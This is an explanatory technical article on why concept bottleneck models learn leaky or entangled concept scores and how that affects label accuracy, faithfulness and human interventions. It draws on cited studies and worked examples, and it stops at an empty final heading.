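# Why concept bottleneck models learn leaky or entangled concepts, and what this does to label accuracy and faithfulness

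## What a concept bottleneck model is and what its concepts are meant to do

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that makes predictions in two steps. It first scores an input, such as a photograph, on each concept in a list that people drew up in advance. It then predicts a label using only those scores, which form a narrow layer called the bottleneck. Given a photograph of a crow, it might assign 0.97 to "black wings" and 0.04 to "striped breast", then predict the label "American crow".

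Researchers built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but networks that go straight from pixels to label soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit doesn't match its concept. Many variants followed. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers, over 80% of which deal only with images.

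Here x is the input, c is the list of true concept values that annotators supplied, and y is the true label. The concept extractor g maps x to concept scores, the label predictor f maps concept scores to a label, and the model's prediction is f(g(x)). The extractor is typically a large image network and the label predictor a small model. To classify birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as the label predictor, with one weight for each pair of concept and species.

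### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts f and g to make a loss small, where a loss is a number that grows with the model's error. Let L be the loss on the label and K the loss on the concepts, added up over all concepts. With sums running over the training examples i, Koh and colleagues compared three regimes:

- Independent training fits the parts separately. The extractor minimizes Σ K(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) and the label predictor minimizes Σ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ). The label predictor therefore meets only true concept values during training, and has to work with g(x) once the model is in use.
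- Sequential training fits the extractor in the same way and freezes it. The label predictor then minimizes Σ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), so it can adapt to the extractor's actual outputs, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing Σ [L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λK(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)].

The weight on the concept loss is λ. Joint training approaches ordinary training on labels as λ falls toward zero, and sequential training as λ grows without limit. The label loss updates the extractor, and so changes the concept scores, only in joint training.

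On the bird task, joint training seemed the best of the three methods. The joint model got 19.9% of the species wrong, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training, and its concept errors were no higher (3.1% against 3.4%). The same network trained without any concept loss got 17.5% wrong, so joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck.

### Soft and hard scores

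A hard score is 0 or 1, so the model marks a bird as either having black wings or not. A soft score can be any real value, and is most often a probability such as 0.97 or a logit, the unbounded number that a squashing function turns into a probability. Most of the models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use soft scores. A score of 0.55 can show that the evidence is poor, for example because the wing is in shadow, but soft scores can also carry much other information. Koh and colleagues fed logits to the label predictor in their sequentially and jointly trained bird models. When they fed a joint model's probabilities to the label predictor instead, the label error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, though the model responded better to human corrections.

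Some models, such as concept embedding models (CEMs), represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Others add a side channel, a path from input to label that bypasses the concept scores.

### Reading the reasons and correcting them

People want concept bottleneck models, even though an ordinary network is often more accurate, because these models are meant to let a person read and correct the reasons for a prediction. A radiologist can see that the model graded a knee as severely arthritic and scored "bone spur" highly. If the supposed bone spur is an artifact of the x-ray, she can lower that score and see whether the grade changes.

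Such a correction is called an intervention. To intervene, one runs the extractor, replaces one or more of its scores with values a person supplies, leaves the other scores alone, and applies the label predictor again without retraining. When the label predictor works on logits, no particular logit means "present", so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values in training for a concept that is present, and to the 5th percentile for one that is absent. They also replaced related bird concepts as a group, reasoning that a person who looks at the wing would judge red, black and brown together. No person intervened in their experiments, and the corrections came from the dataset's annotations, as they do in much of this literature.

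Experiments with people give these promises qualified support. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in all. In one, participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart, and some had help from a six-concept model that was right on eight pictures out of ten. Participants without help got 73% right. Those who saw only the model's label got 79%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those who also saw the concepts got 82%, and those who could change them got 83%. About a third of this last group never changed a concept. The rest got 86%, significantly more than the label-only group, though people who chose to change concepts may also have been more motivated. In the other study, on fraudulent emails, concepts brought no overall gain over the label alone.

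The conditions in the sparrow study favored the model. The six concepts were easy to see, the researchers checked by hand that each was visible in every picture, and they trained the model's two parts independently.

### The bird dataset

Most experiments on these models use Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a birding expert answered yes or no for 312 attributes and recorded how certain each answer was. The answers are noisy; for example, one worker calls a belly red and another calls it rufous.

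Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird attributes by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures are labeled "black wings", every crow in the data gets that label. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left the 112 concepts now in common use. Their other dataset has 36,369 knee x-rays, each with its own values for ten clinical concepts.

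As a side effect of the vote, all photographs of one species share the same list of concept values, whatever each photograph shows. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these per-species values with the original per-image answers and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% when the comparison is limited to answers the crowdworkers were sure of, so careless guessing is not the main cause of the disagreement. Often the bird's pose hides a leg or a tail that the species list describes. More often the worker saw an attribute that the list marks as absent, as can happen with a female whose plumage differs from that of the majority. The per-image answers also contain errors, including descriptions of tails in pictures that show only a head.

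### What high accuracy leaves open

Researchers usually report a concept bottleneck model's label accuracy, which is the share of labels it predicts correctly, and its concept accuracy, which is the share of concept scores that match the annotations after rounding to 0 or 1. The joint model of Koh and colleagues reached about 80% label accuracy and 97% concept accuracy, but these figures alone do not establish that it recognizes the concepts and infers the species from them.

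The per-species labels undercut that conclusion. An observer who recorded what the crowdworker saw in each picture would match the species lists only 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model can score well above that only by predicting what is typical of the species. In the extreme case, it identifies the species and looks up that species' list, which yields 100% concept accuracy without inspecting wings or beaks. Such a model reports black wings for a crow whose wings are out of the frame. The reasons it displays then come from its species guess. A person who corrects "black wings" after looking at the wing gives evidence about the wing to a label predictor that learned to treat the score as evidence about the species.

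Rounding concept scores also hides information they carry about the label. Suppose an extractor gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both correctly round to 1, but the label predictor can use the difference between them to separate the two species, even though that difference has nothing to do with wing color.

Koh and colleagues warned that label and concept accuracy do not show how well a model will respond to corrections. When they replaced a three-layer label predictor with a linear one in their x-ray experiments, both accuracies stayed about the same before any correction, but corrections helped less. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a position paper with a more lenient view of impure scores, also argues that accurate concepts alone do not guarantee an effective bottleneck.

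The property at stake is concept faithfulness: each score reflects its named concept and only that, and the label follows from such scores.

### Entropy, mutual information and complete concept sets

We need two quantities from information theory to measure how much information a score holds beyond its concept. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no answer settles the result. Flipping a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, since guessing heads is usually right. The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the outcomes.

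Mutual information is the amount by which the entropy of one variable falls when another becomes known: I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B). Suppose a friend looks at the fair coin under the cup and calls out a side. A call that is always right removes all the uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit about the coin, while a random call carries 0 bits. If the friend is right nine times in ten, whichever side is up, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the call, so it carries about 0.53 bits.

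If the 200 bird species are equally common, the species label has an entropy of log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. One hard score can carry at most 1 bit of that. A soft score isn't limited to 1 bit, and because the extractor computes it from the whole photograph, it can carry any information about the species that the photograph contains.

The concept list determines how much the label predictor should be able to infer. A concept set is complete if the input provides no further information about the label once the true concepts are known, a condition Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and a label that is positive when at least two of them are true. The three concepts together form a complete set. If one is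 removed, the label is certain only when the other two agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the label is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a predictor that uses only the true values of those two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time.

CUB's per-species annotations are complete, because each species has a distinct list of values that determines it. Its per-image annotations are far from complete. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image annotations alone, the best reached 37.5% accuracy in identifying species, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. They treat the 37.5% as a rough reference rather than a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and a photograph can show degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no answer doesn't record.

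### Leakage and entanglement

Leakage is information in the concept scores that is absent from the true concept values and helps predict the label or another concept. When it helps predict the label, as the decimals do in the crow and raven example, it is called concept–task leakage. In interconcept leakage, the score for one concept contains extra information about another, as when the score for "black wings" also indicates beak shape.

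Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) first reported the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They reduced the x-ray model to one concept at a time and found that, after joint training, it predicted the arthritis grade much better than that concept's true value allows. They attributed this to joint training. Later that year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores leak even when the extractor is trained without task labels, and that the scores of unrelated concepts become entangled.

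Concepts are entangled when their scores depend on one another more than the true concepts do. Some dependence is expected, because black wings and black tails tend to occur together in birds, so faithful scores for them should rise and fall together too. Formal measures of leakage also compare the mutual information that the scores carry with what the true values carry. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), when the scores carry more, a user can no longer interpret a score of 0.97 for "black wings" as the probability that the bird has black wings.

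## Why training for label accuracy rewards leaked information

Joint training minimizes a label loss plus a weighted concept loss, so it rewards leakage whenever leakage lowers the total, which it often does. If a photograph contains information about the label that the true concepts lack, the extractor can lower the label loss by encoding that information in its concept scores. This barely raises the concept loss, which is close to zero for any score near the correct value. For example, when the correct value is 1, scores of 0.95 and 0.99 both give a small loss.

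Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the concept loss, which pushes each score to hold all the information about its concept but does not stop it from holding other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement, as long as one could recover the concept from it.

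Training rewards leakage when it lowers the label loss, which is usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A predictor that sees only the true concepts cannot get its average loss below H(y | c), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. For a predictor that sees the whole input, the lower limit is H(y | x). When the input determines the concepts, the difference between these limits is I(y; x | c), the information that the input adds about the label once the concepts are known. Leakage can lower the best achievable loss by at most this amount. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that this amount is close to zero for a complete concept set, so leakage can barely lower the loss in that case.

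*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of an incomplete concept set. A model recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record. If the biopsy contains any hint of spread, training for correct recommendations rewards an extractor that encodes that hint in the tumor grade score.

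### The majority example

In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, the label is the majority value of three independent concepts, c₁, c₂ and c₃. Annotators recorded only c₁ and c₂, but the input also reveals c₃.

The label is positive half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. On the half of the examples where c₁ and c₂ disagree, the label equals c₃ and a full bit of uncertainty remains. The true values of c₁ and c₂ therefore supply only 0.5 bits of information about the label and limit accuracy to 75%. Leaking c₃ can supply the other 0.5 bits, which lowers the label loss by up to 0.347 nats.

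Mahinpei and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling at about 83%. They reasoned that two of the three concepts give two thirds of the needed information, and that a guess at the third concept is right half the time. This estimate is too high because two concepts settle the label in only half of the cases. The network they trained on the true values of c₁ and c₂ reached 75%.

### A code that leaks the missing concept

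The following scores are invented for illustration. A faithful extractor scores each annotated concept 0.99 when it is present and 0.01 when it is absent. A leaky extractor scores c₂ the same way but uses four values for c₁. When c₁ is present, its score is 0.99 if c₃ is true and 0.95 if c₃ is false. When c₁ is absent, its score is 0.05 if c₃ is true and 0.01 if c₃ is false. The higher value in each pair therefore means c₃ is true.

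All of these scores round to the correct concept value, so concept accuracy is 100%. A linear label predictor can still recover every label. It computes s₁ + 0.94s₂ − 0.97, where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and predicts a positive label when the result is above zero.

| c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | s₁ | s₂ | s₁ + 0.94s₂ − 0.97 | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.951 | negative |
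| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.911 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.029 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | +0.011 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.011 | negative |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.029 | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.911 | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.951 | positive |

The results in the four middle rows are close to zero, so the predictor must multiply the whole rule by several hundred to make confident predictions. With a multiplier of 500, even the smallest result gives the correct label a probability of 99.5%. The code works only while the label predictor receives the extractor's own decimals, so a person who overwrites s₁ with a plain 1 erases the information about c₃.

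Leaking raises the concept loss only slightly. A score of 0.99 for a present concept adds 0.010 nats to the concept loss, and a score of 0.95 adds 0.051. The leaky extractor outputs 0.95 on half of the examples, so its average concept loss is about 0.021 nats higher than the faithful extractor's, but its label loss is about 0.347 nats lower. Since joint training multiplies the concept loss by λ, leaking gives the lower total loss for any λ below about 17.

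A finer code adds even less to the concept loss. If the extractor uses 0.985 in place of 0.95, and 0.015 in place of 0.05, leaking lowers the total loss for any λ below about 137. In general, a gap of δ between the two values adds roughly δ/2 nats to the concept loss, while the label loss still falls by 0.347 nats. No finite λ therefore removes the incentive to leak, because a small enough gap will still lower the total loss. This assumes a noiseless extractor, a label predictor whose weights can be as large as needed, and unlimited training.

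### How training finds a leak, and what gets in its way

Gradient descent can produce such a code through small adjustments to the network. Suppose the extractor starts out faithful and passes logits to the label predictor, which gives each of them a weight of 1. On an example where c₁ is present and c₂ is absent, the predictor gives the label a probability of 0.5. The label loss then pushes the logit for c₁ up with a strength of 0.5 if the true label is positive, and down with the same strength if it is negative. The concept loss resists the downward push with a strength of only 0.01λ, because a score of 0.99 is already almost right. Over many examples, the upward and downward pushes cancel out unless the extractor has a feature related to c₃. If it does, the score for c₁ starts to follow that feature, and the label predictor can then reduce the label loss by becoming more sensitive to small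 differences in that score.

Noise limits this in practice. If lighting and pose make the score for "black wings" vary by 0.02 between pictures of equally black wings, a label predictor cannot reliably distinguish 0.985 from 0.99. The extractor would need a wider gap, which would increase the concept loss more.

Training also limits how large the weights can get. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and Koh and colleagues tried strengths of 0.0004 and 0.00004 for their bird models. The penalty is usually the strength times half the sum of the squared weights. For the rule in the table, multiplied by 500, even the weaker setting would add about 9 nats to the loss, while the leak reduces the loss by only 0.347 nats. Training also often stops before the label predictor could build up such large weights.

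Using logits removes much of this protection. The logits of 0.99 and 0.95 are about 4.6 and 2.9, so a gap of 0.04 between probabilities becomes a gap of 1.7. A linear rule on logits can classify all eight cases with weights of about 6, for which the weaker penalty is about 0.001 nats. Moving both scores closer to 1 further reduces the concept loss the leak adds, without making the leak harder for the linear rule to use. The logits of 0.9999 and 0.999 are 2.3 apart, and a leak that uses these two values lowers the total training loss for any λ below about 770.

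Parisini and colleagues observed a difference of this kind between two joint models trained on an adapted version of Mahinpei and colleagues' dataset. One model passed probabilities to its label predictor and the other passed logits. Both used λ = 5 and reached about 99% accuracy on concepts and labels. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, the model with probabilities was as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the model with logits was 30 percentage points less accurate. Part of this gap may come from the logit values chosen to represent "present" and "absent".

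The same researchers varied λ on several datasets and found that leakage fell as λ rose but leveled off above zero, at a value that depended on the type of model. Once λ reached about 10, the models often learned the label poorly, and in some cases leakage rose again. Raising λ reduced leakage less in models that used logits.

### What trained networks did on the majority example

Mahinpei and colleagues trained networks on a version of the majority example. They drew three coordinates from a normal distribution centered on zero and defined each concept as whether one of the coordinates was positive. The input was seven numbers: two wavy functions of each coordinate, such as sin(w) + w, and the sum of the three squared coordinates. They used 2,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

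They compared three jointly trained models. The first had a score for each of the three concepts. The second had scores for only c₁ and c₂. The third had scores for c₁ and c₂ plus one free unit, which had no concept loss and could in principle encode c₃.

The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on the true values of c₁ and c₂ had a label AUC of 0.875, the maximum possible from those two values. The joint model with the same two concepts reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about c₃.

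To locate the extra information, the researchers measured how well each score alone predicted each concept. Because the concepts are independent, a pure score should have an AUC near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the other two. All values below are for λ = 0.1.

| Model | Score | AUC for c₁ | AUC for c₂ | AUC for c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotated concepts | c₁ | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
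| | c₂ | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| | c₃ | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two annotated concepts | c₁ | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | c₂ | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Two annotated concepts and a free unit | c₁ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | c₂ | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| | free unit | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

In the model with two concepts, each score predicts the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. This is compatible with a complete leak, because the invented code above transmits c₃ perfectly and would also produce an AUC of exactly 0.75. Its s₁ ranks examples correctly by c₃ only among those that share the same value of c₁. It always ranks 0.95 above 0.05, even though c₃ is false in the first case and true in the second. The label AUC of 0.999 implies that the leak is complete. The leak also made each score slightly worse at predicting its own concept, with the AUC falling from 1.00 to 0.97 or 0.98.

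The model with all three concepts leaked too, although its true concepts determine the label. Its scores predict the concepts they don't stand for with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Each score may have run slightly higher whenever the label was positive, which alone would produce an AUC of 0.625 for the other concepts. The model's label predictor also gave c₁ more importance than it has in the true rule, where all three concepts count equally.

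Adding a free unit did not stop the leakage, as the scores for c₁ and c₂ still predicted c₃ with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the free unit does not consistently align with the missing concept, because its AUC for c₃ was 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs. That average is hard to interpret because an AUC near 0 means that the unit tracks c₃ with the sign reversed, which is just as useful to a label predictor. A spread this wide suggests that some runs ended near 0 and others near 1, so the free unit may have carried c₃ in many runs while the named scores also leaked it.

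The researchers repeated the training with λ set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. For every value up to 0.1, the model with two concepts kept a label AUC above 0.98 and an accuracy above 90%, well over the 75% ceiling for faithful scores. At large values, its accuracy dropped far below that of an ordinary network. The best compromise between label and concept accuracy was at 0.1. The drop came at a λ of 10 or less, but in the ideal calculation leaking can still reduce the total loss at a λ of 17, 137 or more, so practical limits evidently matter. The experiment does not show whether the network could no longer leak c₃ or whether the heavy concept loss kept it from learning the label at all.

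### X-ray and bird models

On real images nobody knows exactly how much the true concepts leave out, so the evidence comes from comparing training regimes. The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues measured. The x-ray errors are root mean square errors, which measure the typical distance from the true value. They are calculated on a grade from 0 to 3 and on standardized concept values. The bird errors are percentages of wrong answers. The ordinary network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues got its concept errors by fitting linear classifiers to its internal activity after training.

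| Training | X-ray label error | X-ray concept error | Bird label error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Joint training cut label error by about four percentage points on birds and not at all on x-rays. The joint models used a λ of 0.01 for birds and 1 for x-rays. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high on held-out data. Choosing λ this way adds a second reward for leakage, because leaked information raises label accuracy and does not show up in concept accuracy. At a λ of 0.01, moving one concept's score from 0.99 to 0.95 adds only about 0.0004 nats to the total loss, ignoring the extra weight the researchers gave to rare concepts.

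The gain on birds does not prove leakage by itself. Koh and colleagues describe joint training as letting the model refine its version of the concepts to predict the label better, and the joint model's concept error was slightly lower. Better image features could explain part of the gain, a possibility that the later audit of bottleneck models on CUB examines. The x-ray results gave a clearer sign of trouble. When the researchers lowered λ to 0.01, the scores matched the true concepts less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the label error.

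The one-concept x-ray models of Margeloiu and colleagues are stronger evidence, because a single concept leaves out so much information that the reward for leaking is large. They used the same λ of 1. The true value of a single concept predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, while the joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. The best joint model, with an error of 0.44, used one of the two concepts least informative about the grade, whose true values each gave an error of 0.80. An ordinary network in the experiments of Koh and colleagues did no better, at 0.441. The joint model had apparently learned to predict the grade itself and to pass the result through a unit labeled as a concept.

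Margeloiu and colleagues reported only label errors for these models, so it isn't clear how much concept accuracy the joint models lost. Without joint training, the errors stayed much closer to those from the true concept values. Sequential models' label errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, but several were lower than the error from the true values, which was an early hint that leakage does not require joint training.

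The researchers also compared how much each concept mattered to the predicted bird species in different models. They used integrated gradients, a method that attributes a share of a network's output to each input. Their reference was a label predictor trained on true concepts. Concept importance in the sequential model matched the reference with an R² of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.24 in the joint model. The joint model's label predictor therefore used the concept scores less like a predictor trained on true concepts would, which is consistent with the scores carrying extra information about the species. Attribution methods are imprecise, so this is weaker evidence than the one-concept experiment.

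### When the concepts already determine the label

If missing information drives leakage, the reward for leaking should shrink as the concept set becomes more complete, and the x-ray results fit this. With the true values of all ten concepts, the error in predicting the grade is only 0.16, so the concepts leave out little. With all ten in the bottleneck, Margeloiu and colleagues measured an error of 0.42 for both joint and sequential training. Both errors are well above 0.16 because the models predict the concepts imperfectly from the x-ray. Leaking could help only if the x-ray contained other information about the grade that the extractor could use, and the ordinary network, which could use anything in the x-ray, found none.

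The position paper in defense of leakage shows the reverse on birds. As the number of training concepts falls, models that limit leakage lose more accuracy than models that permit it. With only 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with the same concepts and 500 free units reached 73.3%. The free units are a side channel, so this gap of about 26 percentage points measures how much the missing information adds to accuracy, but not how much of that information would end up in the named scores. The gap is far larger than the four points Koh and colleagues found between joint and independent training with 112 concepts, although the two sets of experiments differ in other ways.

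Even a complete set of concepts can leak label information if the concepts are hard to predict. The per-species bird annotations are complete, so in theory they leave nothing to leak. But when a wing or a leg is hidden, a faithful score would be uncertain and would give the label predictor less information. If the rest of the picture suggests a crow, pushing the uncertain scores toward the usual values for crows lowers the label loss. It also lowers the concept loss, because every crow in the dataset has the same annotations.

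A weak concept loss can also produce leakage when the concepts are complete and easy to predict. Parisini and colleagues tested a label that is positive when at least one of two concepts is present. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the label and with the other concept. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of those scores looked more like the label's than the concept's. Unfaithful scores reduce the label loss only slightly here, since a predictor could compute the label from faithful scores, but with so small a λ, they add almost nothing to the total loss.

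Finally, training can reward leakage when the label predictor cannot compute the label from the concepts, and Parisini and colleagues list an unsuitable label predictor among the causes of leakage. Suppose there are two independent concepts, each present half the time, and the label is positive when exactly one is present. The true concepts determine the label, but no linear rule can compute it from them. Given faithful scores, a linear label predictor can do no better than predict a probability of one half every time, for a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats. An extractor that leaks the label can remove almost all of this loss, twice the reduction in the majority example, even though no concept is missing.

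## Why leakage appears even when the concept extractor never sees the label

Sequential training removes the reward that joint training gives for leaking, but soft scores can still hold extra information about the label. They depend both on whether the concept is present and on how far the input lies from the extractor's decision boundary, where the score is 0.5. Two birds with equally black wings can get 0.91 and 0.97 because one photograph is darker or shows more of the wing. If such differences correlate with the label, a label predictor trained on the scores will use them.

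*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points on a plane. The concept is present in the upper two clusters and absent in the lower two. Each pair has one cluster labeled positive and one labeled negative, so the true concept value doesn't help predict the label. The scores below are for the center of each cluster, assuming the extractor uses a point's height as its logit.

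| Cluster center | Concept | Label | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | present | positive | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | present | negative | 0.73 |
| (1, −1) | absent | positive | 0.27 |
| (−1, −2) | absent | negative | 0.12 |

All four scores round to the correct concept value, but a label predictor can still infer the label from the decimals. In the experiment, the predictor gave each point the majority label of the three training points with the most similar scores. Its accuracy averaged 85.6% on soft scores and 49.5% on rounded ones. Lockhart and colleagues explain that an extractor projects the data onto fewer dimensions, and the projection preserves some of the data's structure, including structure unrelated to the concept.

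### Telling odd from even with "is a 4" and "is a 5"

Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore absent from every image, so their true values could predict the label no better than chance, or 50%. After training and freezing the extractor, the researchers trained a second network to predict the label from the extractor's two probabilities, and it was right 69% of the time.

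They traced the result to the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. An image's position along this direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a 4" and "is a 5" scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with that position, so both scores roughly encoded it.

The missing digits make the leak look larger than it would usually be. An extractor that never sees a 4 learns only to give low scores, and nothing in its training ties the remaining variation in those scores to the shape of a 4. Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test with concepts for 3 and 4. With those digits missing, soft scores gave 67.3% accuracy and hard scores 50.5%. With all ten digits present, soft scores gave 64.2% and hard scores 59.6%. Faithful scores should give about 60% in the second case, since they determine the label for the fifth of the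 images that show a 3 or a 4, and guesses for the rest are right half the time. Leakage therefore added about 17 percentage points with the digits missing and about 5 with them present.

### When predicted concepts beat true ones

Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task with two input features and three concepts, exactly one of which is true of each point. The boundary between positive and negative labels cuts across the concepts, so the concepts only partly predict the label. About 60% of the labels are positive.

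| What the label predictor receives | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concept scores, squashed to between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Predicted concept scores, unsquashed | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The extractor with unsquashed scores picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet its scores were far more useful for predicting the label than the true concepts. Because exactly one concept is true of each point, the three scores add up to roughly 1 and lie close to a plane. On that plane, they form a mildly distorted copy of the original two-feature map, including the label boundary. Squashing the scores distorts the copy more and makes the boundary harder to learn.

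Both versions used the same data and concepts, but changing the output function changed label accuracy by more than six points. High label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease using the concept "increased tremors". Even if its tremor score predicts the diagnosis well, tremors and Parkinson's may not be strongly correlated in the data.

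### Meaningless concepts

If soft scores carry information about the input, even meaningless concepts should help predict the label. To test this, Mahinpei and colleagues used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again labeled odd or even. They defined each concept as whether a weighted sum of the pixel values, with random weights between 0 and 1, fell below a random threshold. The table gives averages over ten runs.

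| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that worked directly on the pixels reached 99%. With 100 random concepts, soft scores come within seven points of that.

Accuracy with hard values levels off at about 78%, probably because these concepts are so alike. All the random multipliers are positive, so each concept mostly measures how much ink the digit contains. Many such concepts together determine the amount of ink closely, which helps because a 0 usually has more ink than a 1, but they contain little information about shape. A more varied set of random concepts might do better.

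Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that hard scores can also carry more information than intended, while Lockhart and colleagues say that rounding prevents leakage completely. The number of concepts explains much of this disagreement. Lockhart and colleagues tested only one or two concepts, too few for rounded scores to describe the input in any detail. A hundred hard scores can hold far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify a species in CUB.

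Hard scores that match the true concept values exactly contain no leakage in the strict sense, because whatever they reveal was already in the concepts. But hard scores can leak through their errors. Suppose a short list of concepts includes "black wings", and the extractor misses it more often on ravens than on crows because raven feathers reflect more light. Among birds with black wings, a score of 0 then makes a raven more likely. Each such score is weak evidence, but a label predictor can combine hundreds of them.

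### Averaging rounded scores

Rounding also discards information about the extractor's uncertainty, which can help predict the label. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for every point with a negative label, because the clusters with and without the concept overlap completely. A label predictor can do well on this dataset if it has access to the extractor's uncertainty.

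Their remedy uses dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network during training. They leave dropout on after training, run each input through the extractor repeatedly, round every output to 0 or 1, and use the average as the concept score. A score of 0.7 then means that the rounded output was 1 in 70% of the runs.

| Dataset | Rounded once | Average of rounded outputs | Ordinary soft score |
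|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to label | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% |
| Concept never present | 47.4% | 48.7% | 98.1% |
| Concept slightly ambiguous for one label | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.5% |
| Concept undeterminable for one label | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| Odd or even digits, no 3s or 4s | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.3% |

The averaged scores stay near 50% where the concept should be no help, and rise where uncertainty is informative. Averaging the soft outputs without rounding them first left most of the leak in place, with 83.7% accuracy on the first dataset. When the outputs are rounded first, all the runs agree far from the boundary, so the average is 0 or 1 whatever the exact distance, but it still varies with distance near the boundary.

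The 95.2% in the fourth row also comes from information that the true concept values do not contain. Using that information counts as leakage under a strict definition, but Lockhart and colleagues treat it as a legitimate use of uncertainty. They did not test the method on models with many concepts, where small amounts of information in each score could add up.

### Concepts written as text

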